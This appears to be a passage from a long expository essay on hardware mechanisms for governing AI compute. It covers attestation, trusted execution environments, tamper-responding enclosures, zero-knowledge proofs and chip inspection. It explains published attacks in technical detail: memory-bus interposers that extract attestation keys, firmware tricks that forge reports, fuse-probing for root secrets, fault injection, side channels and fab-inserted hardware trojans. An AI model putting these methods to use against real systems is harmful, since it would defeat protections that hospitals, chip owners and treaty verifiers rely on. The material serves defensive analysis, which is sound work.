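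Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. A proof that unforgeable signatures exist would also settle the P versus NP question, which is still open. Cryptographers therefore estimate the right side of the bound from the best attacks they know. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, the best known attack is little better than guessing keys. There are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so a machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all. In ten years, it would have about one chance in a trillion of finding the key.

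### SIKE and WPA2

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key that its designers expected to resist quantum computers. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a certain kind of map, between two elliptic curves. In July 2022 the US standards institute NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of its competition for new standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version, which was meant to be about as strong as a 128-bit cipher, in about an hour on a single processor core.

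SIKE's reduction was correct, but the problem it relied on was easy. Each party publishes its curve and where its secret map sends certain points. Castryck and Decru combined those points with Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem to break the scheme. The general isogeny problem, which does not provide those points, still appears to be hard. The design behind SIKE had been public since 2011, so eleven years of failed attacks were weak evidence that the problem was hard.

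The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 failed even though the mathematical problems it relies on remained hard. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new session key. A 2005 proof showed that this handshake keeps the key secret and authenticates both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read traffic anyway. If the access point gets no reply to its third message, it resends it. An attacker within radio range can block the reply so that the laptop receives the third message twice. Each time, the laptop installs the same key and resets its packet counter.

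The counter matters because the laptop encrypts each packet by combining it with a string k computed from the key and the counter. After a reset, two packets m₁ and m₂ use the same k:

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who can guess one packet can then read the other. The session key stays secret, as the theorem states. The model did not include key installation, so the proof could not require that a key be installed only once. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key. An accelerator could have a similar flaw if it credited its allowance again each time it received a copy of the current permit.

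### Quantum computers and AI cryptanalysis

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures by making factoring and discrete logarithms easy. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA key in under a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million. In March 2026, a Google team estimated that fewer than half a million qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. These machines would be far larger than any that exist, but the estimates have fallen quickly even without new hardware.

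Quantum computers would weaken ciphers and hash functions much less. The best general quantum attack on a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, which have to run largely one after another. Even at a billion steps a second, the attack would take centuries.

Encrypted messages are at risk today because an attacker can store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. Permits are safer because forging an expired one is useless. But if a chip has the issuer's public key in its wiring, nobody can replace that key later, so the signature scheme must stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. ML-DSA avoids the known quantum attacks but relies on newer assumptions about lattices. Signatures built only from hash functions are longer but rely on fewer assumptions, so they would be a sensible choice for some of the independent blocks in Petrie's design.

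AI's clearest successes against cryptography so far have been in finding bugs in code. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the company AISLE with an AI system. These were programming errors, which verified code could exclude. An unexpected mathematical attack would be worse because every correct implementation would fail at once. SIKE was broken by such an attack, which connected its recent design with a 25-year-old theorem from a different area. AI systems trained on most of the mathematical literature may be good at finding such connections, and an attacker who found one would have no reason to publish it.

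### Zero-knowledge proofs

The Google team withheld the circuit behind its 2026 estimate, since attackers might one day use it, and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the data that makes it true. An AI company could similarly publish a hash of its computing logs and prove that no training run in them exceeded a legal limit, without showing the logs to anyone.

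A small example, due to Claus Schnorr, shows how this is possible. Let g be an element of a group in which anyone can compute y = gˣ from x but nobody can feasibly recover x from y. A prover wants to show that she knows x:

1. She picks a random number r and sends a = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. She sends s = r + cx.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ = a·yᶜ.

If the prover could answer two different challenges c and c′ for the same a, with answers s and s′, she could compute x as (s − s′)/(c − c′). Someone who does not know x can therefore prepare for at most one challenge and will almost certainly receive another, a property called soundness. The verifier learns nothing about x, because he could have produced an equally convincing record himself by choosing c and s first and computing a = gˢ/yᶜ.

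Most practical systems avoid interaction by having the prover compute the challenge as a hash of the earlier values. The hash has to include y as well as a. If it covers only a, a cheat can pick any a, compute c, choose s at random and then solve the final equation for y. The proof passes verification even though the cheat does not know the x for that y. In 2022 Trail of Bits reported errors of this kind, which it named Frozen Heart, in several zero-knowledge libraries. These implementations accepted forged proofs even though the published protocols were sound.

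Google's proof had a different weakness, because it certified only that a particular program had examined a secret circuit and confirmed its size. In April 2026 Trail of Bits exploited bugs in that program to produce a valid proof that it had a better circuit than Google's, which it did not. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific result. A regulator would likewise have to trust the program that decides whether a log is compliant. The company could also commit to a false log, and a zero-knowledge proof about that log would still be valid. Preventing this would require the chips themselves to sign records of what they had run.

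### Attestation for the licensed accelerator

The device number in Petrie's firmware permits gives the issuer no evidence about the firmware on the chip, or even that the request came from a chip at all. Attestation would supply this evidence as follows:

1. *Device key.* The factory stores a random secret in the chip's fuses, tiny links that can be set once. The chip derives a private key from it, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
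2. *Measured boot.* At power-on, the chip runs a short program in read-only memory. This program hashes the next piece of firmware before starting it, and each stage does the same for the stage after it. If m is the measurement so far, the new measurement is H(m, H(next stage)), so a change to any stage alters the final value.
3. *Signed report.* The issuer sends a random nonce. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, the final measurement and the version numbers of its firmware.
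4. *Verification.* The issuer checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the maker, and compares the measurement with a list of approved firmware. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that no version has a known flaw. Only then does it sign a permit.

Attestation is more informative when the approved firmware has been formally verified. The proof establishes H ⇒ S for one exact file, and attestation is evidence that the distant chip has loaded that file. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the measurement identifies the code but does not show whether it is safe. A chip with a back door in its firmware would still correctly report the hash of that firmware.

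Old firmware needs special treatment, since an owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw, use the flaw to take over the chip and then report a newer version. AMD's server processors counter this with a chain of hashes. In simplified form, firmware with version number v receives the secret

seed(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root secret

Newer firmware can compute the seeds of older versions by hashing further, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to get a newer seed. An attacker who takes over version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11. This depends on the root secret staying inside the chip.

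Attestation also does not show where a chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. The work found that a client could verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The owner of an unapproved accelerator chip might likewise forward the issuer's challenge to an approved chip. A permit naming the approved chip would not work on the unapproved one, but nothing similar protects confidential data once the wrong machine can decrypt it.

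### What the makers exclude

Attestation is already sold commercially as part of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine and its owner. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes them as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines from the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to manage its customers' virtual machines. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to graphics processors.

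AMD's threat model assumes that whoever runs the hypervisor is hostile but that whoever houses the hardware won't attack the silicon or the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory. This is odd because, as Asad and colleagues point out, the cloud company usually does both. The model may be reasonable for a customer who fears a hacked hypervisor more than a physical attack by a technician. It is much less useful for the licensed accelerator, whose owner is the suspected attacker and keeps the machine in a private building.

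### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, three attacks showed how little money an owner would need. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

WireTap reads the encrypted data on the older DDR4 memory bus, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) compares its cost of under $1,000 with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for similar equipment. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system.

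Neither attack breaks the cipher. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When Intel's software signs an attestation, it processes a secret number k in small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. The attackers first record the ciphertext of every entry. They then watch which ciphertext the processor reads at each step, and so recover k. For a message hash z and a signature (r, s), the private key d follows from the standard formula for these signatures:

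d = (s·k − z)/r

The attack needed only one signature. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, with protection against tampering and replay. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Battering RAM changes the memory's behaviour instead of only observing it. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. The attack works only on DDR4. KU Leuven, where much of the team works, put the cost at less than 50 euros.

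*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an active attack on DDR5 memory that uses $159 of parts. An interposer causes an error in a write command, so the memory module discards the command, and then blocks the signal that would report the error to the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not check whether data is current.

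On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to keep the trusted firmware from clearing a new page table, the record of which physical memory a virtual machine may use. Entries they had prepared stayed in the table and gave their own virtual machine access to any address. They could then replace that machine's recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program, and Intel's firmware signed the false report without any key having to leave the chip.

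| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | Nobody can watch the memory bus. |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia attestation that relies on them | under $1,000 | Nobody can watch the memory bus. |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under 50 euros | An address always leads to the same memory cell. |
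| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | A write that the processor sends reaches memory. |

Chuang and colleagues got around Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from a graphics processor. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel attestation, and passed the checks while running the workload with no protection. An accelerator's attestation is therefore of limited use if another chip has to attest to the rest of the machine. One advantage of accelerators such as the H100 is that their main memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to insert a circuit board between the two.

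Intel and AMD responded similarly to all of these attacks. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had never promised its memory encryption would provide integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and it declined to issue a vulnerability number. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, though its effect on AMD's system was more limited.

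Intel recommended an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop DDRop from altering other customers' virtual machines, but would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machines, which matters more for the licensed accelerator.

### Attacks without physical access

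The makers cannot excuse software attacks in the same way, because their threat models cover them. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that malicious start-up firmware can leave the chip's internal routing unlocked. The attacker then diverts the writes that AMD's security processor makes to set up its table of memory permissions. The writes are lost, but the processor still reports that it has set up the table. The attack worked every time and let the researchers forge attestation reports. AMD issued firmware updates.

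By September the same line of research had produced *Mior* (2026), which redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The device gives the expected answers, so the start-up checks succeed even though the protections are still missing. This is a familiar kind of refinement failure, in which the start-up procedure is correct in any model where a write to memory always takes effect, but the attack breaks that assumption.

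Some attacks reach the root secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the security processor. The chip prevented this code from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Shen and Qin therefore proposed setting the bits to 1 one at a time, restarting the machine after each and checking whether the derived key had changed. A changed key would mean the bit had been 0, and an unchanged key would mean it was already 1. After 256 restarts, an attacker would know the whole secret, although the chip's own copy would by then be all ones. They also described another way to obtain the secret, by making the chip accept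 firmware signed with the attacker's own key.

With the root secret, an attacker can compute the seed for every version and sign reports as if the firmware were fully updated. AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need for action because their method depends on the earlier flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* likewise describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. This reply is not very convincing, because the chain of hashes is meant to stop an attacker who takes over old firmware from impersonating new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that it fails to do so on these chips.

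### Who relies on a forged report

A verifier cannot tell which machine produced a signature made with an extracted key. Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for any processor, including one with no protections. Everyone who accepts the maker's certificates is therefore at risk.

The permit issuer would sign permits for chips whose altered firmware no longer counts operations. A hospital that rents an accelerator would send patient records to a machine whose operator can read them, and an AI company would lose its model weights in the same way. The operator could also return false results. Two governments that used attested logs to verify a limit on training would each see evidence of compliance from machines that were breaking the limit. A thief who extracted a key from someone else's chip could sign a record of a forbidden run in that owner's name.

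Once a key is known to have leaked from one model of chip, honest owners of that model are harmed too, because their genuine reports become weaker evidence. The maker can revoke the certificates, but then all the honest owners lose access along with the attacker. Otherwise, forged reports continue to pass.

Extracting one key does more damage when devices share a secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all hold the same master key inside SGX. By extracting one node's private key, they obtained the master key and could decrypt the whole network's confidential data. The accelerator's designers can avoid this by giving every chip its own key, and the issuer can refuse to sign more permits for one identity than a single chip could use. An attacker would then have to extract a key from every chip. At WireTap's speed, extracting keys from 10,000 chips would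 take about 7,500 hours with one set of equipment, or about a month with ten sets, whose parts would cost less than $10,000 in total. These figures are only illustrative because WireTap attacks a different kind of chip, but the cost is small for the billion-dollar project in Petrie's threat model.

Keeping attestation out of the basic permit rule is safer. In Petrie's circuit design, each block checks the issuer's signature using only a public key, so a stolen device key does not let a chip run without permits. The issuer would lose its evidence about the firmware but could still stop the chip by withholding permits. Attestation could then support decisions where an occasional forgery is tolerable.

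Users of trusted execution environments have responded to TEE.fail by checking where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now verify that a processor is in a recognised cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected. These measures help if the cloud company is trustworthy, but if the data centre's owner is the suspected attacker, somebody else has to guard or inspect the machines, or the chip needs an enclosure that erases its keys when opened.

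## Tampering, manufacture and inspection of chips

An attacker who wants to read the memory bus has to put a circuit board inside the machine, so an enclosure that erases the keys when opened should stop such attacks. Companies have sold small key-storage devices with such enclosures for decades. An accelerator is harder to enclose because the enclosure has to let out about a kilowatt of heat. The accelerator's owner can also buy spare chips and practise attacks on them in private for years. An enclosure also cannot undo changes that a factory made to the chip before it was enclosed.

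### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The simplest enclosures only leave evidence of tampering. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a security module with a holographic seal, switches under the lid and baffles behind the air vents to keep objects out. A seal helps only if an inspector checks it and can recognise a forgery. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

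A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to intrusion by itself. In one design, a thin wire runs back and forth across the inside of the walls, and a circuit keeps measuring its resistance or capacitance. A drill that breaks this mesh changes the reading. Another design measures how radio waves travel inside the box, which changes when a probe enters. Researchers have so far tested that prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Detecting cold is important because a chilled memory chip keeps its contents for a while after it loses power, so cutting the power may not erase the keys in time.

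These designs work only if the sensors have power, an intruder's tools disturb them more than everyday heat and vibration do, and the chip responds before the intruder reaches the keys. A battery powers the sensors until it runs down. The second condition has failed on individual chips, many of which have a much finer mesh over their surface. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky dissolved the casing of an Infineon security chip, got past its mesh and tapped its data lines with a very fine needle.

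Zeroisation suits devices whose value lies in their secrets. It would do little for the licensed accelerator in Petrie's main circuit design, which stores no secret. Even after an alarm triggered erasure, the owner could still rewire the permit check and go on computing. The alarm therefore has to disable the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do so. Engineers could add capacitors to existing boards to send a destructive voltage through critical parts. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, could be spread through the chip, but only by its designer. The most experimental option is a layer of nanothermite that burns the chip's surface.

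A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. It derives a key from accidental differences between pieces of hardware, so the key doesn't exist while the power is off. Many chips use the start-up pattern of a block of memory, where slight imbalances make each cell tend towards 0 or 1. An enclosure PUF would measure the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change, and the chip can no longer compute the key it needs to sign attestations or decrypt its data.

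The measurements also drift with temperature and age, so the chip has to correct small errors, and a small enough hole may look like such an error. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key can take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds. While the chip is using the key, it holds the key in ordinary registers, where an attacker might read it with a laser or a microscopic probe. To stop an accelerator from computing, the PUF's key has to encrypt something the accelerator can't work without, such as its firmware. A single employee who leaked that firmware could unlock all the chips at once. The word "unclonable" is also too strong, since in 2013 researchers in Berlin read the start-up pattern of one memory chip and altered a second chip to produce the same pattern.

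### Attacks from outside the chip

An attacker may be able to learn a chip's secrets without touching its circuits. A transistor draws current mainly when it switches, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is processing. The changing current also produces a magnetic field that a small coil can pick up near the chip. One measurement is mostly noise, but averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so a signal a hundred times weaker than the noise becomes as strong as the noise after 10,000 measurements. Designers respond by splitting each secret into random parts, so that the power used to process any one part reveals nothing about the whole. The attacker then has to combine several noisy signals, which takes many more measurements.

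In a fault injection attack, the attacker briefly lowers the chip's voltage or fires a laser at it to cause an error. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to replace the firmware and then disturb the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. An unprotected chip can then accept the replacement firmware, which would defeat a permit system that exists only in firmware.

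A common defence is to repeat the check several times. Suppose a disturbance makes one check fail with probability 1 per cent. If failures are independent, two checks will both fail in one of every 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can try once a second would still succeed in under three hours on average. The chip also needs to limit the number of attempts, or to check in so many places that no single disturbance affects them all, as Petrie's scattered blocks do.

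### What a certificate covers

FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that Level 4, the highest, extends tamper detection and response to the entire enclosure. A Level 4 device must also have mechanisms against fault injection and protect itself when someone pushes it outside its normal operating conditions. For operating conditions, a Level 3 device may pass tests instead.

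A laboratory that awards Level 4 has confirmed that these mechanisms exist and work under its tests, but not how much time or money a determined attacker would need to defeat them. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with this rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but their makers publish little about how they work, and Petrie and Aarne are unsure how well they would resist an attack by a state.

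Michael Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge broke an older IBM device, the 4758, by exploiting a flaw in the commands that its software accepted. They did not tamper with the enclosure, so the sensors had nothing to detect.

Infineon's security chips are a clearer case of certified devices that failed. They are used in passports, bank cards and login keys, and are supposed to protect their secrets even when an attacker has the device. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) found that their signing software had leaked information for 14 years. During that time, the chips passed about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories try to break a product.

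The leak was in the routine for elliptic-curve signatures. As in TEE.fail, the attacker targets k, the secret random number used to make a signature. Signing requires the inverse of k, which Infineon's software computed by repeated division, using Euclid's algorithm. Some steps of that algorithm take longer than others, depending on the numbers involved. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random mask, but Roche recovered the disguised number from the timing of the steps and worked back to the private key.

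He studied the software on a programmable smart card with a similar chip, then carried out the attack on a YubiKey, a widely used login key. He had to open its plastic case and place a probe near the chip for a few minutes. The computation that followed took about a day, and he estimates that more engineering would bring it below an hour. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the attack. NinjaLab, where Roche works, still considers it safer to log in with an affected key than without one, because the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and skill.

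If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the leak, the chance that none of them exposed it would have been less than 2 per cent. More likely, the evaluators shared a blind spot. Evaluators are good at trying known attacks, but Roche found no earlier side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm, and a 2020 paper had noted that people considered it safe.

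The proof methods of Athalye and colleagues and of Lau require timing to be independent of secrets for every possible input, whether or not anyone has published an attack, so they would probably have rejected Infineon's routine. But their models do not include power consumption or magnetic fields, so a routine with perfectly regular timing could satisfy the proof and still reveal its key to an attacker who measures the chip's magnetic field with a coil. Evaluators who test a real chip have some chance of finding that kind of leak, which is a good reason to require both proofs and testing.

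### False alarms and deliberate ones

If a million accelerators had tamper-responding enclosures, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, about 1,000 healthy chips would erase their keys or destroy themselves every year. That rate is low for a data centre. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run in which Meta used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. False alarms at 0.1 per cent a year would have added about two, although Meta could have lost a chip each time.

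Even this rate requires a very tolerant sensor. A sensor that checks its reading every millisecond makes about 3 × 10¹⁰ checks a year, so the chance of a false alarm at each check must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the alarm threshold must be about 7.5 standard deviations above the usual reading. A tool that raised the reading by five standard deviations would set off the alarm at only 0.6 per cent of checks and go unnoticed for about a sixth of a second on average. Real noise is less regular, since a failing fan or a passing forklift disturbs many sensors at once.

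False alarms also make each alarm weaker evidence of tampering. If attackers tamper with ten of the million chips in a year and the sensors catch every attempt, only about 1 per cent of the alarms are real, so the issuer could hardly accuse an owner based on one alarm. An owner of 100,000 chips would expect about 100 false alarms a year, so they could ruin a few dozen chips while practising an attack and report the chips as faulty.

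An enemy of the owner could set off alarms, for instance by overheating a room or disturbing its power supply. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes a gentler response, locking the module until an authorised person clears the alarm or resets the module. This prevents permanent damage, but makes the person who clears alarms a target for bribery or hacking. A reasonable compromise for the accelerator would be to withhold permits after a single ambiguous reading and destroy the chip only when several different sensors indicate tampering.

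### A partial theory of tampering

Tegmark and Omohundro asked for a formal model of tamper detection, and cryptographers have had a partial one since 2006. Yuval Ishai and three colleagues showed how to turn any circuit into a larger one that erases its memory when it detects serious tampering with its wires. In their model, the attacker can change the signals on a limited number of wires in each clock cycle, for any number of cycles. The model represents tampering only as wrong bits, so it doesn't cover how hard it is to drill through a wall or how a frozen memory cell behaves.

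An argument about an enclosure needs two premises:

P: every intrusion in the threat model pushes some sensor out of its range at least t seconds before it reaches the key.

Q: the chip erases the key within t seconds of any sensor leaving its range.

P ∧ Q ⇒ no such intrusion reaches the key before the chip erases it.

Engineers could prove most of Q at the register-transfer level with existing tools. P is a claim about drills, acids, lasers and whatever tools people invent later. Neither FIPS 140-3 nor Petrie and Aarne's designs include a formal version of it, so the evidence for P consists of tests. Outsiders can rarely repeat those tests, because makers rely partly on keeping their designs secret.

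### A backdoor that no circuit proof can see

Sensors and enclosures protect a chip only after it leaves the factory. Most chip designers send a layout file, which describes the shape of every transistor and wire, to another company for manufacture. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) showed that someone at that company could add a hidden capacitor of the kind that Tegmark and Omohundro warn about. They put one into an open-source processor and had the chip made.

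The capacitor takes up as little space as one logic gate and fits into an empty spot in the finished layout. It draws a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire's signal changes, and the charge slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely change that signal, so the voltage stays near zero. An attacker's program changes it rapidly. If a small capacitor C₁ repeatedly shares its charge with the main capacitor C₂, each change raises the voltage v on C₂ by

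Δv = C₁(V − v)/(C₁ + C₂)

where V is the supply voltage. If C₂ is nine times as large as C₁, each change closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and without leakage v passes half of V on the seventh change. Above a threshold, the circuit forces a chosen register to a new value. Yang and colleagues chose the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor. The attack worked on the finished chips, and none of the ordinary test programs set it off.

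A proof at the register-transfer level can't detect this, because the design it covers has no capacitor. In a licensed accelerator, the register could be the one that records a valid permit. Petrie's thousands of blocks protect less against this than against a laser, because a factory can alter every block by editing one file. However, a larger number of alterations is easier to find.

An attacker can also change the chemical treatment of existing transistors, adding nothing to the chip, so that a signal is stuck at 0 or 1. This is harder to see, but it is also hard to combine with a secret trigger, so ordinary tests are more likely to expose it. Researchers have also proposed defences against A2 in particular. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) puts a detector on the chip, while *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing sensitive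 wires so that tampering leaves evidence.

### Comparing the chip with its design

The direct way to look for such changes is to photograph the chip and compare it with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips with different feature sizes. Moos, who had designed the chips, played the attacker. He couldn't alter finished chips, so he made ten changes to the design file for each one. In some places the chip then had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in others the two had different cells.

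The defenders ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Area | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
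| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team is cautiously optimistic and expects cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning to help.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and found that better images might not be enough. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. Most of these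 pairs have opposite functions, such as passing a signal on and inverting it.

Their software found every change in the original test because Moos had chosen places at random. A knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small processor in full and swapped two cells in the 28-nanometre version, so that its check of a program's privileges always succeeded. They did not manufacture the chip, but the published pictures of those cells show no difference. A test that tried a forbidden operation would reveal this simple backdoor, and a backdoor with a secret trigger would need more swaps.

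The two look-alike cells at 40 nanometres supply a constant 1 and a constant 0. Suppose a designer used such cells to set the number of cycles that each permit adds to a 64-bit counter. Replacing a single 0 cell with a 1 cell could add 2⁶⁰ cycles, turning a permit for about a week into one for about 24 years. A factory test might never run long enough to reveal the change.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid look-alike cells, which they can do with little extra space or loss of speed. However, their threat model is narrow because it only lets the attacker swap cells from the standard library. They state that no practical defence exists against a factory that can do anything. Microscopes that reveal chemical treatment could expose some further changes, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

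Electron microscopy of this kind also destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain a backdoor that imaging would reveal, a random sample of n chips includes at least one backdoored chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. One chip is enough if the factory altered them all, but if it altered 1 per cent, the inspector needs 299 for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but it either requires a particle accelerator or gives too little detail.

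Today's AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, and none of these results show what imaging would find on them. They are also far larger than the chips scanned. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a chip of 800 square millimetres. Faster equipment exists, and inspectors could concentrate on the permit-checking blocks, but they would then miss a change elsewhere that let the chip compute without those blocks.

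### Guarantees inside AI chips

The most developed plan to combine these protections is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-detecting enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, sees the chip's data and instructions, and can enforce rules on how the chip is used. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the keys and may also disable the chip permanently.

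Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be simple and open to inspection. To guard against a dishonest manufacturer, they suggest buying three processors from different makers and accepting the majority output. The enclosed chips could be cooled by air passing through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or by liquid that circulates in a closed loop and releases its heat at the enclosure wall. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to build than one around each chip, but anyone who opened it, whether to attack or to make a repair, would have access to dozens of chips.

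They hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, which looks optimistic by their own estimates. Adding components or new firmware would take two to four years if all went well, or until 2027 to 2029 counting from April 2025. Building the hardware into new accelerators, and waiting for these to replace older ones in frontier AI development, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer began. On this schedule, the complete system would still be under development in 2026. A prototype that measures a chip's power use already existed when they wrote, and Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of the security software on its chips' internal processors.

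Verifying a chip's location requires less of the hardware. A trusted server sends a nonce, and the chip signs it and replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds comes from within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the signer within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The test locates only the signing key, however, so an owner who extracts the key can leave it on a cheap computer near the server and move the accelerator anywhere.

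Petrie and Aarne consider three kinds of attacker that flexHEG might face. A company that breaks domestic rules has to keep its secret among a few trusted employees, so inspections and whistleblowers add a lot to modest hardware security. A state that secretly breaks a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and it might have helped design the enclosure. A state that breaks the treaty openly could use thousands and wouldn't need to hide the damage. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures.

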